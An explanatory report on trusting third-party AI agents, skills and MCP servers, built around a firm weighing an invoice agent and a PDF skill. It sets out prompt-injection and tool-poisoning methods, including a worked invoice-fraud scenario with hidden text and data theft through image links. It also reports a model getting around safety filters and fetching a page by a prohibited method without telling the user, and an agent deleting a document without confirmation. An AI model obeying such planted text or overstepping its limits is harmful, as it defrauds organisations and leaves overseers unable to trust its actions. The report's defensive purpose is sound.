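# The growing number of AI agents and tools, and how to decide which can be trusted

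## What third-party agents and tools are, and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. An agent can both draft a reply to a supplier and send it, while a chatbot only drafts the reply for a person to send. Many available agents are third-party agents, meaning that someone other than the organisation using them built or runs them. An organisation that wants to use one has to decide whether to give it access to its systems.

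Suppose a firm of 400 people has two such requests to settle. Its accounts department wants an agent, hosted on the vendor's servers, that reads supplier invoices from a shared mailbox and enters them in the accounts system. An analyst wants to add a free skill for extracting tables from PDF files to the agent on her laptop. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. She found this one in a public registry, a catalogue from which people install skills. Nobody at the firm knows the people behind either product. The firm can read every file in the PDF skill, but it can't inspect the inner workings of the invoice agent.

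### How an agent works, and where it is weak

Agents pursue a goal over many steps "by interleaving reasoning with tool calls" (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*). The invoice agent works roughly as follows. When an email arrives, a program assembles a text for the model from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the email. The model responds with a request to call a tool, perhaps the one that opens the attachment. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces another request, first to look up the supplier and, on a later pass, to create an entry for £4,120 due in 30 days. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a request. The model only produces text, and the program turns that text into entries in the accounts system.

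Everything reaches the model in one stream of text. That stream includes both the vendor's instruction to enter invoices from known suppliers and a supplier's sentence about new bank details, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them it should obey. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

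David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database can never run the entry as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens so far. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for language models.

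Developers try to mark this difference by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label it as, say, the user's words or a tool's output, and by training models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied the internal activity of several models to find out why this fails. They wrapped identical passages in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier on that activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed, they found that text that sounds like a user's request registers as one even when its tag marks it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This helps explain why a model trained to refuse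 known attacks can still follow an attack that is worded differently.

How often prompt injection works depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs. Newer or more capable models did not consistently do better on it. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

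The most hopeful figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. But on one evaluation in its own report on the model, Anthropic measured a 3.7% attack success rate without the extra safeguards. A firm that buys an invoice agent usually chooses neither the model nor the safeguards, so the best published figure may not apply to it. Anyone can also email the agent, so an attacker can try many times, which makes a low success rate per attempt less reassuring than it seems. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, a hundred emails would give an attacker about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent.

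### What an organisation may have to admit

Besides hosted agents and skills, requests involve MCP servers and agents that users install on their own machines. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It may run locally, on the user's machine, or remotely, on someone else's.

| Product | Where its code runs | Whose permissions it uses | Can the buyer inspect it? |
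|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The vendor's servers | Those of the accounts the buyer connects | No; only its behaviour and the vendor's documents |
| Locally installed agent | The user's machine, though the model often runs elsewhere | Usually the user's own | Partly: the program files, seldom the model |
| Skill | Wherever the agent that loads it runs | Those of that agent | Yes, every file in the folder, but not what the files download later |
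| Local MCP server | The user's machine | Usually the user's own, plus any credentials the user supplies | Usually, if the source code is public |
| Remote MCP server | Its operator's servers | Those of the accounts the buyer connects | No; only its tool descriptions and its responses |

The permissions column deserves the closest reading. A program that runs on the analyst's laptop under her login can open anything she can, unless something confines it. A hosted agent instead holds an access token, a credential that lets a program act on an account without the password, and what the agent can reach depends on what the token allows.

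ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, were more tightly controlled than MCP servers and skills are. They ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations listed in a manifest, and had to pass a review before appearing in the store. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares later tools with them. MCP servers can run locally with the user's access, and people can install them without any review. The major community marketplaces for skills don't require a security review either.

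### Inside a skill

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic itself used a PDF skill to explain it, one that lets Claude fill in forms. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires very little: a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. The analyst's skill might begin like this:

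```
---
name: pdf-tables
description: Extracts tables from PDF files. Use when the
  user asks for figures or tables from a PDF.
---
Run scripts/extract.py on the file the user names.
Save each table as a spreadsheet in the same folder.
```

An agent loads a skill in stages, to save space in the text the model has to read. At start-up it reads only the name and description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if the instructions call for them. The agent runs extract.py, but only the script's output enters the text the model reads, not its source code. Li and colleagues point out that a script could therefore copy files to a stranger's server and still return a correct table, and the agent would have no sign of the copying. A person can open the folder and read the script, which is an advantage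 over the hosted agent as long as someone actually does it.

The format also has an optional field, allowed-tools, in which an author can list the tools a skill may use. The specification marks the field as experimental and does not require agents to enforce it, so its effect depends on the program running the skill. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes the field into account when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

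### Where the risk sits, and what trust means

Reading the files is only part of deciding whether to trust a skill or an agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of security scanners on a large public registry, separates three layers at which a skill can do harm, and the same division works for agents. The first is the files themselves, which may contain a hidden line in SKILL.md or a script that does more than it should. The second is the tools and MCP servers that the files direct the agent to use, where the risk depends on which systems the agent can reach and what data can flow through them. The agent also reads the tools' descriptions as text, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in one, which security researchers call tool poisoning. The third is behaviour at run time, because an agent with clean files and sensible tools can still take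 a harmful action when it receives a particular PDF.

The firm can examine all three with the PDF skill, but it never sees the files with the invoice agent. It still controls much of the agent's tool layer because it decides which accounts to connect, and it can watch what the agent does in the firm's mailbox and accounts system.

Koc and colleagues go on to say that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the access it requests and the setting of use fit together, and is not a property of its code. Trusting a product therefore means judging that its purpose justifies its access in that setting. Even code that collects stored passwords and sends them to another machine can be legitimate in a password backup tool, but it is theft in a skill that claims to extract tables. The setting can matter just as much. The firm might reasonably let the analyst run the skill on published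 annual reports but refuse to allow the same skill on the computer that holds the payroll.

Li and colleagues describe the same problem more formally. Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent can take, and *D* the smaller set that a skill declares. Nothing in the format confines the skill to *D*, so a user who installs it has in practice granted *A*. The difference, *A* minus *D*, is access the user granted without being asked for it. A fuller description from the author would enlarge *D*, but the skill still wouldn't be confined to it. Shrinking *A* is more effective, and that is up to whoever runs the agent. The same SKILL.md runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's hosted service, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code unless someone switches on its isolation modes.

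### Four reasons for distrust

Some authors publish tools in order to steal. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on the ClawHub registry. Some carried programs that steal passwords, and others opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine. Malice is the first reason people think of for distrusting a tool, and the one that knowing the publisher helps with most.

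An honest publisher can also lose control of a product after the firm has approved it. Someone who steals the password to the PDF author's account can replace the script, exposing everyone who installed the skill, because they approved it by name rather than approving a fixed version of its contents. A hosted agent can be compromised in a similar way through its suppliers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. The invoice agent would need much of the same access.

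A skill can be unsafe through carelessness, even when no attacker is involved. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 402 published skills with ordinary requests and found that 120 (29.9%) could break safety rules written in their own instructions. The figure counts skills with at least one such flaw. It doesn't measure how often users run into one, because the researchers' software searched for requests that would cause trouble. One skill, for the document service Coda, told the agent to publish using a command with a confirmation flag, but the command did not exist. When it failed, the agent published the document another way, without confirmation.

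That case also partly illustrates the last reason, which is that an honest agent can misbehave. The same Coda skill required confirmation before deleting anything "in interactive mode". When asked to delete a document, the agent treated the rule as not applying to an autonomous program and deleted the document without asking. Clearer wording would have helped, but models sometimes break clear rules too. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to do what a user had asked in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). In one case, it fetched a web page by a method its instructions prohibited and did not tell the user. If the invoice agent needed 20 completions per invoice and handled 500 invoices a month, that rate would mean at most about one such event a month. This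 comparison is rough, because entering invoices probably involves fewer restrictions.

Prompt injection can fall under more than one of these reasons. A malicious author can plant it in a skill, and a careless one can leave an agent vulnerable to it, but a stranger can also send it to an agent whose maker is honest and careful. For the invoice agent, the firm therefore has to consider both the vendor and everyone who can email the accounts department.

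## Why the number of agents and tools keeps growing

The firm's staff will probably ask for more products after the invoice agent and the PDF skill. *7 MCP Registries Worth Checking Out* (Simpson, 2025) puts the number of MCP servers at around 100 when the protocol launched in November 2024. In October 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reported 124,267 servers with public source code. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 98,380 skills in two community registries in January 2026, three months after Anthropic introduced the format. Hosted agents are harder to count because their code isn't public and outsiders can't see the ones that companies build for themselves.

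### What the counts measure

Published figures for skills differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things. ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, held 67,453 current skills on 31 May 2026, when Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of it. The snapshot contained 187,423 rows before they reduced it to the latest version of each skill. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May, according to its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026). It had scanned only 60,000 unique skills at the start of that period. Since Liu and colleagues had already found 98,380 in January, ESET must have spent part of the spring scanning skills that already existed. Its figure is good evidence that very many skills exist, but it doesn't reliably show how fast people publish them.

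The main difficulty in counting MCP servers is that many are listed more than once. Tang and colleagues collected 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces and kept the 368,754 that led to a usable repository, an online folder holding a project's code. When they merged records that pointed to the same repository, 124,267 remained, so the average project appears about three times. One marketplace, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 valid listings, more than the number of distinct projects across all 17, so some of its listings must share a repository. This could be because it lists the same project twice or because one repository can hold several servers. Some repetition between catalogues is deliberate. When Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the official MCP Registry, it also published a specification that lets anyone build a compatible sub-registry.

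Double listing seems rarer among skills. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched four marketplaces for software engineering skills in June 2026. Only 6.3% of the skills in their final set appeared in more than one marketplace. They started with 775,790 results and had 25,139 skills after removing duplicates. The same skill could turn up under many of their 110 search keywords, so that drop doesn't show that most skills are copies.

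Many developers never submitted their work to the registry that lists it. SkillsMP, the larger of the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied, automatically and regularly collects skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A weekend experiment can therefore appear beside a finished product. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) tried to separate the two in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*. In June 2026 they found 148,919 distinct GitHub repositories that matched MCP search terms, including both MCP servers and programs that use them. After removing empty and inactive repositories, they kept the 33,319 that had at least three stars (users' bookmarks), three contributors or 50 recorded changes.

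Other listings point to tools that have been deleted or can't be reached. Of the skills that Cao and colleagues judged relevant, about 15% (2,067) belonged to deleted repositories. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 remote MCP servers listed in two registries accepted a connection.

Public counts also leave out MCP servers inside company networks. At a conference in April 2026, MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra described companies connecting MCP to customer records, internal wikis and HR systems "behind every corporate firewall", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). The true number of MCP servers could therefore be well above 124,267, though the number of public servers worth considering is probably far below that.

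### Why people keep making them

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to use a tool had to write a connector for that particular pair, so connecting *M* applications to *N* tools took *M* × *N* connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of *M* + *N*. Ten applications and 50 tools therefore need 60 clients and servers instead of 500 connectors, and the difference grows as more applications or tools are added.

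The protocol gives toolmakers an incentive to add tools, because the maker of the 51st tool can reach every application by writing one server instead of ten connectors. Soria Parra gives this repeated work as the reason people adopted MCP. He has an interest in that explanation, but it fits with the inclusion of MCP in both OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain, another popular kit. The figure of 500 overstates the labour saved, since nobody would have built a connector for every pair of tool and application. Much of the effect probably comes from tools that would not otherwise have reached most applications.

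Skills also benefit from a common format. *@skills* (2026), a study of how agents obtain skills, describes a community installer that supports 75 agents. The installer handles differences in which folders the agents search for skills, so an author can write one SKILL.md file for all of them.

Tools are also very easy to publish. Bloomberry (2026) searched the web addresses of 2 million companies for MCP servers that outside users can connect to. It found 425 at the end of August 2025 and 1,412 six months later, with monthly additions rising from 56 in September to 301 in February. Zapier, a service that links business applications, took from 2012 to 2017 to reach 1,400 integrations. A Zapier integration needs a formal partnership and a review, whereas one developer can publish an MCP server in an afternoon without anyone's approval. This difference is a likely cause of the faster growth,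 though Bloomberry concedes that it also makes the comparison unfair. About half of the companies with an MCP server had no public programming interface, which suggests that many had never thought one worth the effort.

AI now helps write some of these skills and tools. In a collection of 138,000 skill files, *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) reports explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4%. The true share is probably higher, because many generated files carry no such signs. One contributor supplied 17,284 skills, which would be hard to do by hand. The evidence for MCP servers is more indirect. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools only passed requests to an existing programming interface. AI models can write such routine code quickly, but the study did not measure how much of it they wrote. At Uber, software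 automatically turns internal services into MCP tools, and a language model writes the tools' descriptions.

Established software companies are also adding to the supply. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the 3D program Cinema 4D both gained built-in MCP servers in September 2026. According to *@skills*, Amazon's cloud division publishes 138 official skills, Google 92 and the search company Elastic 70. One supplier can also create many servers at once. Bloomberry found several car dealerships with the same four tools, almost certainly from a single software vendor. An agent or a server could therefore reach the firm in a routine update to its accounts software, without anyone requesting it.

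Some employees build their own agents. Uber has a tool for making agents without programming, and in April 2026 the company reported more than 1,500 agents active each month and over 60,000 agent runs a week. Uber has more than 5,000 engineers, so a firm of 400 people would expect far fewer agents. But the people who install skills are often ordinary employees rather than developers, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Writing a skill also takes little more than writing instructions.

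Agents can also look for tools without a person choosing them. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP and ClawHub as ways for agents to discover and select tools to suit the task. This could encourage a small company to publish a server in the hope that an agent will find it and buy something. Bloomberry imagines a ski rental shop that would never build an interface for programmers but might spend an afternoon on one for AI customers. So far this is only a plausible cause of the growth, because the download figures do not separate installations by agents from installations by people.

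### Signs of slowing and concentration

New listings have slowed on at least one large registry. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three snapshots of ClawHub and found that it nearly doubled, from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 on 22 June. Of the skills visible in June, 26,229 dated from March, 14,994 from April, and fewer still from May. The registry held 68,096 by 14 July. Its June total was slightly below the 67,453 that Koc and colleagues had recorded three weeks earlier, either because listings were removed or because the two teams counted differently.

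The number of new MCP repositories on GitHub that passed Chidambaram and colleagues' filter peaked at 4,026 in March 2026, then fell by about 15% a month. Part of this fall comes from the filter, because a project created in May had less time to collect stars or changes before the researchers counted in June.

The official MCP Registry has grown greatly. An undated early count by Alderson found just over 1,150 servers there. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* showed 78,140 listings, nearly all from that registry.

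Use has grown faster still. Monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. One project can download a kit many times, so these figures don't give the number of servers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) measures use more directly and reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level.

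Most of this activity involves a small part of the catalogue. AgentMarketIndex could measure installations for only 24,806 of its listings, and ten of those accounted for about 65% of the measured installations. The real share is uncertain because at least two of the ten name general programming packages that people install for other reasons. The *2025 AI Agent Index* reports that nearly all the agents it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so two hosted agents from different vendors may share a weakness in the same model.

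A firm that used only the most popular products would have far fewer to check, but the analyst's PDF skill probably isn't one of them. In June, 77.86% of skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment, so she can't assume that someone else has looked at hers.

### What differs from earlier catalogues

Earlier software catalogues also outgrew their review processes. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It found weak vetting and showed that developers could use their own servers to change what a skill did after Amazon approved it. Researchers also found rule-breaking extensions in browser extension stores that resembled ones already vetted and stayed available after discovery. OpenAI's GPT Store grew larger than either of the skill registries that Liu and colleagues examined. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 custom GPTs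 (versions of ChatGPT that users had configured and shared), which found 2,051 that broke the store's policies.

A skill can run on the analyst's laptop with her own access, whereas a custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers. A reviewer has to judge a skill's instructions as well as its code. These differences, rather than the number of products, set the present situation apart.

Control over distribution is also weaker. Amazon can remove an Alexa skill from the only store that offers it. When Liu and colleagues collected their data in January 2026, no agent vendor ran an official central registry for skills, and community registries copied theirs from GitHub. If one registry removes a bad skill, the original and other copies can remain available. ClawHub scans skills before listing them, but its checks don't cover copies downloaded elsewhere.

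### How much one reviewer could read

Xiong and Zhang point out that if a registry grows while the time available for review stays fixed, reviewers can inspect a smaller share of its listings at the same depth. The length of a skill gives a rough estimate of how much one person can review. Cao and colleagues found that the main file of a software engineering skill averaged 2,078 tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 1,560 words, or six and a half minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Someone who read for seven hours without a break could get through about 65 files. At half an hour per skill, to allow time for checking scripts and thinking, they would finish 14.

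The table compares these speeds with the number of new ClawHub listings, calculated from Xiong and Zhang's snapshots. The actual numbers were somewhat higher, because skills that disappeared before the next snapshot are not counted.

| Period in 2026 | New listings per day | Reviewers needed just to read the main files | Reviewers needed at half an hour per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 846 | 13 | 60 |
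| April | 500 | 8 | 36 |
| 22 June to 14 July | 206 | 3 | 15 |

Even at the summer rate, spending half an hour reviewing each skill would occupy 15 people every day, including weekends, for one registry. They would also have to recheck skills that change, and by June, 41% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version.

The firm has to review only the products its staff want to use, not a whole registry. If each of its 400 employees asked for one new product every three months, the firm would receive about six requests per working day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one person more than three hours a day.

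## What a third-party agent can do inside an organisation

The time a firm should spend reviewing a product depends on how much damage the product could do once it has access. For the invoice agent, this is mostly decided at set-up, before the agent reads any emails.

### Inherited permissions and access tokens

Set-up usually takes a few clicks. An administrator signs in to the firm's email service, sees a list of the permissions the vendor wants, and presses "Allow". The email service then issues an access token to the vendor, usually through a standard called OAuth. The vendor's servers send the token with every later request, and the email service checks that the token is valid and permits the request. The firm repeats the process for its accounts system. The vendor now stores two tokens, and anyone who copies them can use them without access to the agent, unless the firm has tied them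 to particular machines.

An agent's permissions seldom match its task closely. The invoice agent only needs to read one mailbox and create entries in the accounts system, but if the finance director sets it up from her own account, it may also inherit her power to approve payments. ASD's ACSC gives everyday examples of the same mistake: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

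Access can also outlast the reason for granting it. In another of the agency's scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts up. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, the agent keeps relying on those old checks. The attacker gets into customer accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### The confused deputy

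An attacker doesn't need a stolen token if the agent will use its own on the attacker's behalf. Suppose the firm regularly buys from a supplier called Hartley Paper, and someone sends the accounts mailbox a convincing Hartley invoice. At the foot of the PDF, in white text on a white background, is a sentence saying that Hartley has changed banks and that its record must be updated before the invoice is entered. If the prompt injection works, the following happens:

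1. The agent opens the attachment, and all its text, including the hidden sentence, enters the stream that the model reads.
2. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and requests the tool that edits supplier records, supplying the attacker's account number.
3. The vendor's program sends the request to the accounts system with the firm's token.
4. The accounts system finds that the token permits edits to supplier records, and makes the change.
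5. The agent enters the invoice as usual. At the next payment run, the firm pays Hartley's genuine invoices into the attacker's account.

The attacker could send an email but had no access to the accounts system. The agent had access to both, which makes it a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into acting on their behalf. Only the model made a mistake. The accounts system followed its rules, so a stricter password policy would not have helped. A token without permission to edit supplier records would have stopped the attack at step 4.

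An employee can also exploit an agent's access. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of what that person may have been doing on the network.

Even intact logs may not reveal the problem. In the agency's purchasing scenario, an intruder works through a minor tool to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action. A log entry typically records which account acted, what it did, when, and whether the system allowed it. For the Hartley fraud, the entry would show the invoice agent changing a supplier's bank details with a valid token, as it would if Hartley had changed banks. It would not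 include the hidden sentence that prompted the change. That sentence passed through the vendor's servers, and the firm's only copy may be in the original PDF.

In the purchasing scenario, the organisation had not reviewed the agent's permissions since first deploying it. Its other agents had meanwhile come to trust the purchasing agent's output, so they would treat an altered contract as sound.

### Tool poisoning

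Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description. Suppose the analyst connects her agent to a free remote MCP server that converts currencies. The description of its conversion tool, which she will probably never read, could include an instruction to first open the newest payroll file and copy its contents into the tool's "notes" field. If the model complied, the server's operator would receive the payroll along with the amount to convert, and the analyst would still get a correct conversion.

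Many agents put the descriptions of all connected tools into the text the model reads at the start of every session, so a poisoned description can influence work unrelated to its own tool, such as how the agent uses the mailbox. A malicious invoice, by contrast, affects the agent only when the agent opens it.

ASD's ACSC also notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) lists several ways to exploit this with skills, including invented ratings and endorsements and false claims that a skill runs only on the user's own machine. In the paper's account, the model chooses a skill by comparing descriptions and declared permissions, without seeing the steps each skill will carry out. The paper adds that the usual protections for software packages, such as digital signatures, can confirm that nobody has altered a skill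 but not that its description is honest.

### Tools that are safe singly and unsafe together

Stealing data takes one more step than changing a record, because the data has to leave the organisation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information out.

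The invoice agent could acquire all of these from three unremarkable tools:

| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in outside text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up suppliers and past invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Email a supplier with a query | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer who considered each tool separately would have little reason to refuse any of them. But together they let a stranger email the agent, ask for a list of what the firm pays Hartley's competitors, and receive it by reply. The firm might also approve the tools months apart, when the last one looks like a minor improvement. Twenty tools can form 1,140 different sets of three, but the firm doesn't have to test every set. It only needs to fill in a row like those above for each tool and check whether the agent's tools together have a "yes" in every column.

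The last column is the hardest to fill in correctly, because many ordinary functions can carry data out. Willison's examples include loading an image and offering the user a link. An agent can put stolen text into the web address of an image, and requesting the image sends the text to whoever runs the server. A firewall that allows web browsing will usually allow this too. Willison's list *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A guide on a web page contained instructions in tiny type that led the agent to collect passwords and code, then send them out by visiting a malicious site in its browser. Filters that look for confidential text can also miss it, because a model can summarise or paraphrase the data first, as Badhe, Chung and Tiwari point out.

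A single product can provide the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes that exposed the private code. Willison lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers had found such weaknesses since 2023. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. They can't do that for a user who combines tools from several makers, as MCP encourages people to do.

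In *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, a reply to Willison, Bowley argues that people underestimate how much the problem restricts agents. His examples of private data and untrusted input include invoices and supplier documents, so his argument applies directly to the invoice agent. The agent has to read outside text to do its job, and it needs the firm's records to match an invoice to a supplier. The firm can realistically remove only the agent's ability to send information out, for example by having it save its queries as drafts for a person to send.

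Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. Given the results of the public competition, "easily" now looks too strong for the best-protected models, though repeated attempts remain a danger. His test also covers only data theft. The Hartley fraud doesn't require the agent to send anything outside the firm, because the firm itself sends the money, so an agent that passes the test can still do serious damage.

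### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, stored access tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to take data from these customers' Salesforce accounts on a large scale.

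According to a security notice in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft still had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. Drift tokens let the intruder query customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for passwords and keys to other services. On 9 August, the intruder used other Drift tokens to access a very small number of Google email accounts.

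One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system late on 12 August and spent much of 14 August studying how the support team worked and how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 access tokens for its own services, which customers had probably pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

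CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The gap is probably there both because Google counted cautiously and because victims were reluctant to come forward.

Investigators from Google's security firm Mandiant say the intrusion started on 22 March. Salesloft detected the problem on 20 August, about five months later and 12 days after the thefts began. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens the same day. In its notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, gave no hint that the tokens had been stolen. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after losing the data.

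Restricting the tokens to Drift's own internet addresses would probably have contained the theft. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, according to Salesloft, and the intruder connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from others. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, along with narrower permissions and alerts for large exports. An export alert would have come too late to stop a three-minute copy, but an alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address could have come more than four days earlier. Cloudflare also began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week. The intruder took less than five days from first login to theft, so weekly replacement would have helped only if it had happened to come in time.

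### The Vercel breach

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, lost data in 2026 through an AI product it had never bought. The product was Context.ai's "AI Office Suite", released for consumers in June 2025, with agents that could write documents and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

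The security company Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer it believed was affected, and shut the environment down. It realised only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' access tokens.

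The intruder used one of those tokens to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, and through it the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then used this access to reach the company's internal systems and decrypt customers' environment variables, the settings an application reads when it runs. These often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back later, but the variables the intruder decrypted were not marked this way.

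Vercel does not say how many customers were affected. It first identified a "limited subset" and later a small number of further accounts. Context.ai's product had hundreds of users across many organisations, so other companies may have been exposed too. Both companies made the breach public on 19 April, about two months after the malware infection. It is unclear how long the intruder spent inside Vercel, because the company's bulletin does not give the date of the first entry.

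Several measures could have contained this breach. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings let an employee grant such broad access to a work account. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but companies can require an administrator to approve new applications, which would have blocked this one at sign-up. Context.ai could also have cancelled every stored token as a precaution when it found the intruder in March. Vercel customers who had marked their passwords and keys as sensitive were better protected.

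Arcade, a company that sells agent security, concludes that the breach involved no prompt injection and no flaw in a model or in MCP. It blames an old pattern in which an outside application stores many long-lived tokens with broad access, so one break-in exposes every connected organisation. The Drift theft fits the same pattern, and neither intruder had to deceive an AI system. A vendor of invoice agents with a few hundred clients would hold a similar collection of tokens, and an intruder who stole them could rob a client even if the agent never made a mistake.

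### Harm without an attacker

Carelessness alone can cause some kinds of damage. The analyst's PDF skill instructs the agent to save each table in the same folder as the original file. If the script names the first table in every report "table1", each new report overwrites the last one's figures. Other careless mistakes leave openings for attackers. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari cite research that found security-critical defects in up to a quarter of published skills.

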